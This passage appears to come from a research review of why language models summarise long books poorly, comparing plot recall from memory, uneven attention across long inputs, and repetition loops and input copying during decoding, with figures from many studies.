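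The name test measures how well a model recalls a book's wording, but the recall view is about the plot. A model might fail to name a character in an obscure passage and still recall how the story ends. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model recalls the book, but a low score does not rule out recall of the plot.

GPT-4 also estimated publication dates more accurately for books that were more familiar to it. Chang, Cramer and colleagues gave it 250-word passages and asked when each book first appeared. Its answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the most familiar tenth of books and 14.5 years for the least familiar tenth. They also asked how much time passes within a passage, which can be worked out from the passage itself. GPT-4 seemed to do better on the most familiar tenth, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it vanished when they compared the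 most and least familiar fifths. Summarising a classic is more like estimating its publication date, because a model can learn both the plot and the date from what other people have written about the book.

### GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on the same kind of test

The models in *Speak, Memory* are older than those in the title-only experiment, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested both of these newer models on English passages from 20 books. In a version of the name test that allowed longer passages, GPT-4o got 38.6% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 8.5%. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, got 33.1%, so the 8B model's low score is probably largely due to its size.

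They also asked the models to identify the book and its author from a passage averaging about 65 tokens. GPT-4o did this correctly 92.3% of the time when the passage contained a character's name. A model that can usually recognise a well-known book from a few sentences will almost certainly still recognise it in BookSum, where the title pages are missing. A full-text prompt therefore does not rule out recall, and the first page may be enough to prompt it.

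### Fifty plots from memory

Retelling a book's plot is harder than recognising the book, and Coronado-Blázquez (2025) tested how well models can retell a whole plot from memory in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*. He gave six models only the title and author of 50 well-known books, from the *Iliad* to *A Game of Thrones*. The models were Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt asked for a very detailed account of the original book's plot, not that of any film or television version, and ruled out literary analysis. He ran each model five times per book because a model's answers vary between attempts.

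He compared the results with summaries from the study-guide site SparkNotes. ROUGE-1 was around 50 on the scale used above, and BERTScore was high for every model. The figures are not directly comparable with those of Saxena and colleagues, who used different books, prompts and references, but they confirm that models can score well without being given the text. Over the five attempts at a book, BERTScore hardly changed, while ROUGE-1 sometimes varied by as much as half its value. The wording changed a good deal, as one would expect if the models had learned the story rather than a fixed text.

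Coronado-Blázquez doubted that either measure would catch factual mistakes, so he also used the models as judges. Each of the six graded every model's summaries, including its own, against SparkNotes on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them. A 5 meant that a summary covered about half the core elements, and a 7 meant that it had all the major events and characters but simplified the subplots. Gemini 2.0's summaries received an average grade of 7.9 and GPT-4o-mini's 7.5, while Llama's and Mistral's averaged 5.9. As judges, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini gave average grades of 5.4 and mostly agreed with each other, whereas Mistral gave an average of 8.8 and hardly distinguished good summaries from bad. Only Gemini clearly favoured its own summaries.

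Average grades for most books were between 6 and 7, with *Pride and Prejudice* highest at 7.46. *The Man in the High Castle* averaged 5.9, but some summaries of it got nearly perfect grades and others nearly the lowest. In DeepSeek-R1's summary, an amateur scientist called "Franklod Farnsworth" invents a time machine. This doesn't happen in Philip K. Dick's novel, and Coronado-Blázquez thinks the model was drawing on the television series, despite the instruction not to. In Llama's summary of *Brave New World*, Lenina is married to Henry Foster and the ending is invented.

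These mistakes are evidence that a model summarising from memory can mix a book with its adaptation or fill gaps with plausible events. When Llama acted as a judge, it sometimes described summaries as copied word for word from Wikipedia, but Coronado-Blázquez checked and found no matching passages. He also found no significant correlation between the judges' grades and either ROUGE or BERTScore. The gains in the title-only experiment may therefore overstate how accurately Llama and GPT-4o told the plots.

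A study of 50 famous books found no sign that longer books got worse summaries. This fits the recall view, since a model that never receives the text does not have to process a long input. But because all the books were famous, the study cannot show how models summarise obscure ones.

Tests of newer models give the recall view less support. Hicke and colleagues found that when nine models summarised novels from the title alone, an average of about 23% of the sentences matched no chapter, compared with 5% when the prompt contained the novel. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually wrote more complete summaries when given the text, although summaries from memory were better for a few famous books.

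### What the view predicts

If models recall plots, their summaries should score higher for more famous works. A summary of *Dracula* should score higher than one of a forgotten novel of the same length and difficulty, even when the prompt contains the full text. Saxena and colleagues report only averages for each collection, so their results cannot be used to test this.

Studies do show a link between a book's fame and how well models reproduce its wording. *Memorization* (2025) measured how much of 32 books a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model could reconstruct from their openings. The model tended to reproduce more of the books that had more reader ratings, with a correlation of 0.5. Popularity made no difference for books that appeared after the model's training data ended. Fame therefore seems to matter only because it affects what gets into the training data.

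The view also predicts lower scores on works absent from training. With a title-only prompt, scores should fall steeply, because the model could only guess a story from the title. Srivastava and colleagues found this pattern in the name test, where accuracy on books from 2024 was close to zero. But a steep fall with a title-only prompt would be only weak evidence for the view, since a model that reads well also cannot summarise an unknown book from its title.

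The sharper test is to put the full text of new books in the prompt and compare the summaries with those the model writes for famous books of similar length and difficulty. The summaries of the new books should be clearly worse if the model had been recalling the famous plots from memory, and about as good if it had been reading the text.

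## The view that models read the text but lose track of long ones

A second explanation for poor summaries is that models do use the supplied text, but unevenly when it is long. On this view, having the text usually helps, even with a famous book. The summary suffers because the model neglects some chapters, or because it makes more mistakes as its own output grows. If so, an unknown novel of 600,000 tokens should be as hard to summarise as *The Count of Monte Cristo*, and a short classic should cause little trouble.

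### Twenty-five classics, with and without the text

The best evidence that the text helps comes from books that the models almost certainly knew already. Fu and colleagues had two literature experts choose 25 public-domain works from the list Coronado-Blázquez had used. They range from *A Doll's House*, with fewer than 30,000 words, to *The Count of Monte Cristo*, with almost half a million (close to 600,000 tokens). GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both have million-token context windows, so every book fitted whole and truncation cannot explain any failure in this experiment.

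Each model wrote five summaries of each book from memory and five from the text. The memory prompt gave the title and author. The full-text prompt left both out and told the model not to use "any internal or previous knowledge" of the book. Both prompts were otherwise based on Coronado-Blázquez's prompt.

Fu and colleagues then paired each of the five memory summaries with each of the five text summaries, giving 25 pairs per book. GPT-4.1 and Gemini each judged the pairs from both models, deciding which summary was more complete. A pair scored 1 if the memory summary won, −1 if the text summary won and 0 for a tie, so a book's score could run from −25 to 25. The team ran the whole experiment at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.9 (a higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random).

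The text summary won on average for every combination of writer and judge, at both temperatures. Most books had negative scores, and many scored below −20, which means the text summary won nearly every pairing for those books. Its advantage was smaller when Gemini wrote the summaries, whichever model judged them. Raising the temperature reduced the advantage only slightly.

If the text added little to what the models remembered, the pairings for such famous books should have split about evenly. Saxena and colleagues got a different result with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored higher when given a title and year than when given the text. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are newer and have larger context windows, but the experiments also differed in that one measured completeness and the other measured overlap with a reference summary.

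Summaries written from memory did score higher in many settings for four works. *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but between −3 and −25 when GPT-4.1 did. *Ulysses* had positive scores in most settings, though they varied widely with temperature. *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 for some combinations of writer and judge.

Fu and colleagues suggest that summaries of *The Count of Monte Cristo* written from memory avoided the difficulty of processing such a long text. That is plausible for the longest book in the set, but it doesn't explain the results for *Hamlet*, which is only about 30,000 words long. GPT-4.1 also had no such trouble with *Hamlet* or *The Divine Comedy*. Verse, drama and an experimental style may matter as much as length.

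Some of Gemini's text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, though they had not reached the output limit. Gemini tended to summarise chapter by chapter, and Fu and colleagues think the large number of sections may have been the problem (the poem has 100 cantos). But a few incomplete summaries would not be enough to produce the scores. If a complete text summary always beat a memory summary and an incomplete one always lost, one incomplete summary out of five would raise the book's score from −25 to −15, and four would raise it to 15. A score of 19 or more implies that nearly all of Gemini's text summaries of the poem did worse than its summaries from memory.

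### Weaknesses of the comparison

The judge had only the two summaries, not the book. It was asked which summary was more complete and had events or characters missing from the other. The instructions did not mention accuracy, so an invented duel would count in a summary's favour.

This flaw probably favoured summaries written from memory, because Hicke and colleagues found that models write more unsupported sentences when they lack the text. Summaries written with the text did better overall despite this, which makes that result more convincing. The four exceptions, where summaries from memory did better, are less convincing, although Fu and colleagues read samples of the summaries of those works and generally agreed with the judges.

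Summary length, however, may account for some of the advantage in completeness that models gain from having the text. In the experiment by Hicke and colleagues, summaries averaged 763 tokens with the novel in the prompt and 477 without it, and a longer summary has room for more events. But a model with more to report would also naturally write more.

The order of the two summaries could also have affected the scores, because language models acting as judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position. The judge's prompt puts the memory summary first, and Fu and colleagues do not mention repeating any comparison with the order reversed. A preference for the first position could be part of the reason GPT-4.1 gave memory summaries better scores than Gemini did.

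Nobody can check whether the model followed the instruction not to use prior knowledge, and these books are famous enough to be recognised without their titles and authors. The experiment therefore compares memory alone with memory and text together. It shows that the text adds something, but not how well either model would summarise a long book that was not in its training data.

### Text beyond the window and text in the middle

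Truncation is the simplest way for length to harm a summary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites book summarisation as a case where the limited context window is a problem. A window of 128,000 tokens would hold only the first fifth of the longest book in BookSum. The model would then have to guess the ending, recall it or leave it out, which may partly explain the advantage of title-only prompts on BookSum.

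Even when a text fits in its context window, a model may use some parts of it better than others. In question answering, models have tended to do best when the relevant passage is near the beginning or end of the prompt and worse when it is in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews earlier work that traces the pattern to self-attention, which gives tokens at the beginning and end a disproportionate share of attention, whatever their relevance.

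The effect has become much smaller in question answering. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five positions. They note that in earlier tests of this kind, GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. In their own English test, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Scores varied even less for DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering. But finding one answer among 20 documents is much easier than following a plot through a novel.

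In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) measured faithfulness, the extent to which the source supports a summary's statements. They used sets of news stories, sets of scientific abstracts, and scientific papers divided into sections. They used a small model to check each summary sentence against every document or section and kept the highest score, so that a sentence about the third section was not penalised for being absent from the first. On four of the six collections, most models' summaries were less faithful to the middle of the source than to the beginning and end.

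Wan and colleagues also rearranged the documents to put the most important ones first, in the middle or last. This changed the faithfulness of GPT-4o's summaries of scientific papers by about a point. On the only collection with inputs of roughly book length, around 88,000 words each, faithfulness was 62.7 with the important documents first, 66.5 with them in the middle and 84.6 with them last. Each of these inputs was a set of 100 separate documents, though, so moving one doesn't disrupt a story.

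In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer a question about a long text and quote the passages that supported the answer. The models often neglected passages from the middle. Training them on 2,352 artificial documents, with evidence placed in known sections, made them quote from a wider range of positions, so at least some of the neglect is not a fixed limit of their design.

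### Position effects in whole novels

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, used real novels to test the effect of position in the text. They collected 16 novels averaging about 100,000 tokens. Most were published in January 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. They divided each novel into chunks of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o listed the facts in each chunk at three levels: main points, supporting points and details. It then wrote two questions about each chunk, one on its events and one on its themes, making 814 questions in total.

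Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, received the whole novel with one question at a time and answered each with a short summary. Deng and colleagues counted how many of the listed facts each summary contained. The table gives the six models' average for questions about events, by where in the novel the chunk came from.

| Position of the chunk in the novel | Main points | Supporting points | Details | All facts |
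|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 86% | 53% | 24% | 40% |
| Second fifth | 83% | 51% | 22% | 38% |
| Third fifth | 91% | 50% | 23% | 40% |
| Fourth fifth | 85% | 48% | 23% | 39% |
| Last fifth | 89% | 60% | 31% | 47% |

Deng and colleagues describe this as the models being lost in the middle. Their averages look more like the models covering the end best, since the first fifth of the book did hardly better than the middle three fifths. The larger models included more facts than the smaller ones, but their coverage was about as uneven. The low figures for details are less worrying than they look, because each chunk had about 16 details and a good summary would leave many of them out. But that is true of every part of the book, so it cannot explain why the last fifth did better.

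The newer models that Hicke and colleagues tested also favoured endings. The researchers matched summary sentences to chapters and scored each match's position in the novel from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end). The average was 0.54 for Wikipedia summaries, 0.53 for summaries written from the title alone and 0.57 for those written with the novel in the prompt. The averages differ only slightly, but for most of the models the matches peaked clearly in the last part of the book, and the tendency was stronger in larger models. A model working purely from memory should distribute its sentences in the same way whether or not the prompt contains the novel, so the shift towards the ending is evidence that the models were using the text, but unevenly.

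Chapter coverage also supports this view. Summaries written from the title alone skipped 42% of chapters on average, compared with 27% when the novel was in the prompt and 22% for summaries written by people. Across all prompts, three small models skipped 43% to 45% of chapters, Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 24%, and GPT 5.4 skipped 17%, less than the human writers did. The strongest models of early 2026 therefore did not leave out large parts of novels, though they may have given the chapters unequal space.

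Hicke and colleagues measured attention in one of the small models, Qwen 3.5 9B, as it summarised four novels. For each summary sentence, they found the chapter that received the most attention and checked whether the sentence was about that chapter. This was true of 86% or 95% of sentences, depending on the prompt, for *Carmilla*, a novella of 17 short chapters, but only 25% or 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters. Four books are too few to separate the effect of length from that of style or plot, but we would expect such a drop if the model had trouble finding the right part of a long text.

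### Mistakes near the end of a long summary

The length of the summary matters as well as the length of the source. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) examines where unsupported statements occur in a summary. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini summarised texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The models were asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to about 30% of the source's length, or 1,600 to 2,000 words for the longest texts.

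Yang and colleagues used one language model to break each summary sentence into simple factual claims and another to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported each claim. They divided every summary into five equal parts and compared the last part with the average of the first four. In Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, the first four parts averaged 0.76 and the last scored 0.67. For medical papers of the same length, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The drop was smaller for government reports, at 0.02 to 0.07.

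Three of the four models showed this pattern fairly consistently. Mistral's long summaries mostly did not, and in several cases their last part scored slightly higher than the rest. It is unclear which model produced one set of Wikipedia results, because the main text attributes the numbers to Llama and an appendix attributes the same numbers to GPT-4o mini. But in both sets the appendix gives for these two models, the last fifth scores lowest or ties for lowest.

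To test whether scores decline simply because summaries leave their vaguest material for last, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles in the same way. The human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, while Llama's fell below 0.6. Llama's attention also shifted towards its own earlier output as the summary went on, whereas Mistral's stayed about the same. This fits the idea that a model gradually stops using the source and builds on what it has already written, but comparing two models cannot establish the cause.

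Yang and colleagues say that the length of the source made little difference to the drop in short summaries. Their figures for Llama leave some doubt about this, because the drop was 3 points for texts of 1,000 tokens and almost 13 for texts of 8,000, although it rose and fell at the lengths between.

They did not test books or film scripts, but their longer outputs are about as long as the reference summaries in BookSum and MovieSum, so the effect could well occur when models summarise books and scripts. If it does, it would probably affect the ending, which usually comes in the last part of a plot summary. They discarded summaries with repeated sentences or paragraphs, so repetition loops cannot explain the decline.

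Summarising the source in pieces reduced the problem in this study. With 7,000-token sources, the drop at the end was 10.3 points when Llama wrote the summary in one go and 2.0 when it used the hierarchical merging method from *BooookScore*. But Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's summaries were less faithful overall with either merging or incremental updating than with a plain prompt. When updating, the model tended either to keep its existing summary or to concentrate on the newest document. Working in pieces may reduce the drop at the end of a summary but add errors elsewhere, and whether it helps overall probably depends on the model.

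### Statements that are not in the source

Deng and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in their models' summaries of novels. They found that 95% of faithfulness errors were statements absent from the source, and only 5% misreported something in it. Nearly all of the misreports gave the wrong person or thing, or the wrong relation between them. If losing track of a long text mainly meant confusing its characters and events, misreports should be much more common.

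The 95% figure is probably too high, because the summarising model had the whole novel while the checking model received only the 4,000-token chunk on which the question was based. If the summarising model answered a question about chapter 3 and added a true fact from chapter 20, the checking model could count that fact as absent from the source. The checking model's verdicts were 91.6% accurate when measured against those of three experts, but the paper does not state that the experts had read the novels.

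The rest could be invented or recalled. A model that has lost track of the plot may fill the gap with a likely event, such as a reconciliation in a romance. It may also add something it learned in training, from a study guide, a film version or another book. Neither kind of statement appears in the supplied text, so a checker that has only this text cannot tell them apart.

Invention is the more likely explanation for the novels in this test, because most of them were published after the models' training data ended. Recall is still possible, because some of the novels belong to series. For example, a model could have learned about the setting and recurring characters of *A Conventional Boy* from earlier books in Charles Stross's Laundry Files series.

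## The view that the faults come from text generation and weaker models

Repetition loops and input copying may have more to do with how language models generate text than with books. A model produces a summary one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text in the context window, including the summary so far. Once a sentence has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes more likely. On this view, a model could follow or remember the plot well and still fail to summarise it.

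If the faults come from text generation and weaker models, changing the method of choosing tokens should change how often they occur, even with the same model and book. Obscure novels should cause the faults as often as famous ones, and the faults should become rarer as models improve.

### How a repetition loop forms

At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a decoding method then selects a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Pure sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold such as 0.9.

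Suppose a model has written "He opens the door." and that this sentence is five tokens, counting the full stop. Each time the model repeats the sentence, each token becomes more likely to follow the one before it again. The table uses invented probabilities that are the same for all five tokens, with the rest spread thinly over many other tokens.

| Copies already written | Probability that each token continues the repetition | Chance of another full copy, pure sampling | Chance of another full copy, top-p at 0.9 | Chance of another full copy, greedy decoding |
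|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 17% | 28% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 44% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Under pure sampling, the chance of a second copy is 0.70⁵, or about 17%. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tenth of the probability, which raises each repeated token's share from 0.70 to 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or 0.78. After three copies, the repeated token has a probability of 0.95, which exceeds the 0.90 threshold. Top-p then discards every other token, and the loop cannot end unless the probability falls again. Greedy decoding cannot leave the loop even after the first copy, because no other token can be more likely than one with a probability of 0.70.

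With pure sampling, the model can always stop repeating itself, but it may take a long time to do so. If the probability of continuing the repetition stayed at 0.99 per token, the model would write about 19 more copies on average before stopping. At 0.999 it would write about 199 more, or roughly 1,000 tokens, which is about the length at which many of Llama's summaries seem to have been cut off.

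Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculated these chances for eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated each of 150 passages up to 200 times and called a loop "locked" when the decoding method left only the repeated tokens to choose from. Pure sampling locked none of the loops. Top-p sampling at 0.9 kept 71% to 100% of them locked through the last ten repeats, depending on the model. A lower temperature makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, applied before top-p, a token locks at a probability of about 0.82 instead of 0.9.

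Chen and Wang supplied the repeats themselves in that experiment, but they also let models write freely with the settings the models' developers recommend. Llama 3.1 8B fell into a loop in 7% of its responses to prose-writing prompts and 16% of its responses to prompts for lists, tables and other structured text. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0% and 21%. None of these tasks involved summarising a book. If Llama repeats itself much more often when it summarises one, the decoding method can't be the only cause, and the long prompt must also contribute.

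Developers can discourage loops with a penalty that lowers the probability of repeated text. A popular one, DRY, grows with the length of the repeated stretch, but it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk to protect formatting. Chen and Wang found that it misses loops in which these marks come every few tokens. When they inserted a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the locked loops stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% when the colon came after every eight. Film scripts and the dialogue in novels are full of these marks, so DRY could easily miss a loop of short copied lines.

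Chen and Wang added a second penalty based on how often a passage has recurred. In 1,800 structured responses from five models, this cut the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to zero. However, penalties can also discourage necessary repetition. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points because a derivation has to reuse its expressions, just as a summary has to reuse the names of its characters.

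### Why repeated text becomes likelier

Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2020 when they showed that decoding methods that seek the most probable text tend to produce bland, repetitive writing. They proposed top-p sampling as a remedy.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probabilities a model gives to its tokens. They took sentences from books and Wikipedia, repeated each one up to 100 times and gave the result to a model with 750 million parameters. The second time a sentence appeared, more than 90% of its tokens had a higher probability than the first time. For example, a model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone, because it can copy the word from the earlier sentence.

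The effect occurred even with strings of random words, but it was stronger for sentences that were already likely. A model that always takes the most probable token writes such sentences. People very rarely repeat a whole sentence straight away. In the Wikipedia articles that Xu and colleagues used, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

Researchers disagree about why language models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two main explanations. The first is that models learn repetition from repetitive training text. In support of this, Huayang Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 in 2023 on text collections sorted by how repetitive they were, and found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and in the output. The second is that networks develop circuits for copying during training. Both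 could be true, since training data affects which circuits form.

Neither explanation accounts for why a model starts to repeat itself at one point in a text and not at another. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, suggest that loops start where the right next step is hard to learn. If the correct step should have a probability of 0.7, but the model cannot distinguish it from four wrong ones, each of the five gets 0.14. An easy alternative with a probability of 0.3, such as restating the last fact, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding always selects it.

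Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small transformer that had to find a path through a simple network of points. With greedy decoding, it moved back and forth between the same two points and reached its goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. A model that can't tell which of several events in a novel matters next may face a similar problem, but Pipis and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning, not summarising.

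The 2025 studies of models' inner workings examined what happens once repetition is under way. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable kind of content, and searched for features that cause repetition when strengthened. Strengthening all the features they found in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised a repetition score from 0.25 to 0.66 on questions that ask for lists. Strengthening randomly chosen features raised it only to 0.27.

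That increase is partly a result of the method, since Yao and colleagues selected the features for having this effect. The reverse test is more informative: when they switched the repetition features off, the score fell to 0.18. On everyday questions, where the model repeated itself less to begin with, the score fell only from 0.15 to 0.14. The most consistently found features were those that responded to names, times and mathematics, with names the most likely to cause repetition. If the same holds for summaries, those of novels with large casts might be especially prone to repetition.

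Identical repetitive text can come from different processes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) had open models from the Pythia family continue 16,000 sentences from their first 50 characters, using greedy decoding. The models began to repeat themselves in 82% of cases. The researchers then put each repeated passage into a new prompt twice, which made the models repeat it again. In the spontaneous loops, the models gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start, while in the prompted loops the probability started low and rose with each repeat.

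Mahaut and Franzon also compared the attention heads, the units that carry out self-attention, in the two kinds of loop. Some heads mattered in only one kind. Two heads contributed to both, but in spontaneous loops they reached full strength only after about two repeats. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else starts a spontaneous loop and that a copying mechanism joins in once the context contains two identical passages. This fits with *LoopGuard* (2026), which describes loops as a self-reinforcing state that is hard to leave. A remedy that works on one loop may therefore fail on another.

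### How attention heads copy from the prompt

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current tokens in the context and raises the probability of whatever followed them. That earlier occurrence is in the model's own output when the model is stuck in a repetition loop, and in the prompt when it copies its input.

Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The captain opened the sealed letter and read it aloud", and a model begins a sentence of its summary with "The captain opened the". An induction head will raise the probability of "sealed". If the model writes that word, the match is one word longer, and "letter" becomes even more likely. A summary has to mention the story's people and objects, so it constantly creates chances for this kind of copying.

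The average book in BookSum has nearly four times as many tokens as the average script in ScriptBase, and so nearly four times as many places where a match could occur. Common phrases probably matter less than rare ones, because a phrase such as "he looked at" may have dozens of different continuations in a novel, while a phrase that occurs only once has a single continuation.

Copying could also lead a model to repeat itself in a loop. After the model has copied a passage, its context contains that passage twice, in the prompt and in the output. In Mahaut and Franzon's experiments, two copies were enough to fully activate the shared copying heads. That would explain why Saxena and colleagues found passages that were both repetitive and taken word for word from the source.

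### Copying by seven reasoning models

*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models copy as the prompt gets longer. It tested seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-3.5-Plus, GLM-4.7, QwQ-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each arithmetic problem took 10 to 20 steps, and the figures it needed were scattered through a long text full of irrelevant numbers.

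Their measure, the overlap rate, counts the sequences that match the source instead of the new ones:

Overlap = (sequences of n tokens in the output that also occur in the prompt) ÷ (all sequences of n tokens in the output)

Fang and colleagues used sequences of three tokens to capture the total amount of copying and sequences of ten to detect long copied passages.

Every model copied more as the prompt grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The overlap in three-token sequences rose from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least, and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Some of this increase would occur without copying, because a longer prompt contains more distinct three-token sequences that the output can match by chance. Ten-token matches are much less likely to be due to chance. At 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning also occurred in the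 prompt.

Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. In DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning on 64,000-token prompts, accuracy was between 55% and 64% as long as the overlap on ten-token sequences stayed below 0.4. Above that, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. Only about one response in nine had an overlap above 0.4.

Harder problems might have caused both the copying and the errors, so Fang and colleagues compared problems with the same number of steps. Among ten-step problems, accuracy was 68.8% when the overlap was between 0.2 and 0.4, but 6.2% when it was between 0.4 and 0.6. Difficulty, as measured by steps, therefore doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. But the comparison cannot establish that copying caused the errors, since a model's earlier mistakes may lead it to copy.

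DeepSeek-V3.2 also copied more of the relevant figures and less of the filler when it answered correctly. Fang and colleagues used this finding to design a reward for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model received 1 point for a correct answer, plus 0.1 times its overlap with the relevant passages, minus 0.3 times its overlap with the irrelevant ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. Ruler and LongBench-v2 test long-text retrieval and comprehension, and the last column averages the scores on these and two other tests.

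| Reward in training | Overlap, Ruler / LongBench-v2 | Reasoning tokens, Ruler / LongBench-v2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.9% / 24.9% | 4,290 / 5,657 | 73.7 |
| Correct answers only | 35.7% / 27.2% | 2,808 / 4,677 | 80.2 |
| Correct answers and relevant copying | 36.6% / 28.5% | 5,727 / 6,833 | 78.5 |
| Full reward, with the penalty for irrelevant copying | 27.0% / 22.6% | 2,066 / 3,989 | 82.3 |

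The full reward, which encouraged relevant copying and penalised the rest, reduced copying and improved the scores. Rewarding relevant copying without the penalty led to longer reasoning and worse scores than rewarding only correct answers. In a separate test on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, using the penalty without the reward for relevant copying also did worse than rewarding only correct answers. Discouraging all copying is therefore a poor remedy, at least for tasks that depend on finding the right figures.

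In one example, a model had to find the three most common words in a long list of invented words. Before the extra training, it copied the list into its reasoning until it ran out of tokens, with an overlap of 97.6%. After training on correct answers only, it did not copy the list, but it repeated one word, "hldjac", until it ran out of tokens again. After training with the full reward, it answered correctly in 2,920 tokens. Training that stops a model from copying its input can evidently still leave it prone to repetition loops.

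These measurements all concern reasoning, mostly about arithmetic, not summaries. A model might copy heavily in its reasoning and still write a clean summary. The reward would also be hard to apply to a novel. An arithmetic problem has a few relevant sentences, but a plot summary needs material from the whole book, so there is no obvious set of irrelevant passages to penalise.

### Models built to copy

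Copying is also a skill that models need. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, have appeared earlier in the same stretch of 4,000 tokens. They argue that copying is harder for standard models to learn than it should be, and they built models with a separate component for it.

In an ordinary model, the final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The additional component instead gives a probability to every earlier position in the context and proposes the token found there. The model combines the two:

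Probability of a token = (1 − λ) × probability from the ordinary layer + λ × probability from the copying component

At each step, the model computes λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to the copying component. Suppose λ is 0.8, the copying component gives "Dashwood" a probability of 0.9, and the ordinary layer gives it 0.1. The combined probability is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.74. Training includes no instructions about when to copy.

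Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with and without this copying component. The 1.7-billion-parameter models did better on long inputs when they had it. With standard self-attention, the score on the Ruler test rose from 33.6 to 39.6. The biggest gain was in models whose attention reaches back only 256 tokens. Their score for finding a number hidden in texts of up to 64,000 tokens was 14.3 without the component and 99.4 with it. The models also relied on the component more as the text grew longer.

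The results for summarising were mixed. On texts of up to 16,000 tokens, the score fell from 11.8 to 10.2 with standard self-attention, but rose from 6.4 to 10.8 with the short attention span and from 8.4 to 14.0 in a design that combines the two. The models were very small and their scores were low, and the scores do not measure how much of each summary was copied. Still, together with the results of Fang and colleagues, these results make it unlikely that a strong ability to copy ruins summaries. A more likely cause is copying when the task calls for new wording.

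### Whether stronger models have outgrown the faults

Within a family of models, larger ones loop less. Pipis and colleagues tested reasoning models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. A small model trained to imitate QwQ-32B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B itself. The gap between LLaMA 2 and GPT-4 in book summaries also fits this pattern.

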